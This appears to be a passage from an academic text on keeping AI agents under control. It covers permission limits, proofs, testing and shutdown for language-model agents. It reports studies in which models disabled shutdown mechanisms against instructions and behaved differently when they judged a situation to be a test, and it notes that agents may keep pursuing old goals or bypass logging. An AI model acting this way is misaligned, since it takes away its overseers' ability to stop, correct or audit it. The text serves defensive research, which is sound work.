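The account also helps to show where oversight failed before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had several warnings, and the failure lay in its decisions to continue, which better monitoring alone would not have fixed.

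Chin and colleagues' definition of control does not require people to control AI systems directly. A hospital could stay in control of its blood tests while its robot ignored every order, provided porters could take over and the robot did no harm. They also stress that control depends on whose control is being assessed and at what level. The manufacturer may be able to change the robot's goals remotely when the nurse beside it cannot. Their definition is therefore broader than designer control as used here, which concerns one agent and the people who set its goals. It also lets those who set a goal decide what counts as achieving it reliably, so a hospital with low standards could call itself in control of a dangerous robot.

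### Tools that carry over to language-model agents

Limits on means carry over most directly to language-model agents, which act by calling programs. Developers can restrict which programs an agent may call. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends giving each program narrow permissions. The vehicle agent it describes, for example, can change settings only within fixed limits and in ways that people can reverse. A single broad permission can undo these limits, because an agent that can run any command on a computer has, in effect, an unrestricted plan library.

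A prohibition in a prompt resembles a norm that the agent can break, except that no designer has fixed its weight. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested one such instruction in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) by giving models a series of simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before the models had finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism even when their instructions told them not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, a model did so in up to 97% of runs. The models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where designers usually put standing rules.

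The rates varied greatly with the wording, and the models have since been succeeded by newer ones, so the figures can't be used to predict what a hospital's robot would do. But the models could disable the mechanism only because they could edit the files it depended on. Designers can deny an agent access to its shutdown mechanism even if they don't know how the agent would weigh an instruction to leave it alone.

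Developers can still use proof to check the software around a language model, although the model itself has no readable plan rules for a checker to follow. They could assume that the model might propose anything, as the convoy study did for messages from outside, and try to prove that the surrounding program never carries out an irreversible action without a person's approval. Such a proof would hold however the model behaved, as long as every action went through that program. It would not cover harm from a series of actions that were each permitted.

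Testing is the check that weakens most when a language model replaces a BDI program. Testers can count the branches in a BDI program's tree of goals and plans, but they can only sample the behaviour of a language model, which can respond to any text with any other text. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, writes that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around $10^{-8}$ per hour, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. To show such a rate with 95% confidence from operation alone, a robot would have to run for about $3\times10^8$ hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years. A thousand robots would need 34 years, and the earlier hours might no longer count if the model changed. Models may also behave differently when they classify a situation as a test, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

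The methods for withdrawing a goal from a belief-desire-intention agent apply in part to agents that run on language models. An operator can stop the program that runs a model without the model's cooperation. Replacing the goal of a running agent is less dependable, since Menon and colleagues found two models that kept pursuing the old goal after the researchers had edited the prompt. An operator could instead stop the agent and start a new one with the new goal and none of the old history, but would lose any useful work in that history.

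Stopping a program does not stop everything it has started. A language-model agent may have sent messages, launched other programs or passed work to other agents, and these can carry on like the robot's lift call. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends logging every interaction and using actions that the software can undo or offset with another. An operator who cancels a task can then work through the log, though it will be incomplete if the agent has found a way to bypass the logging software.
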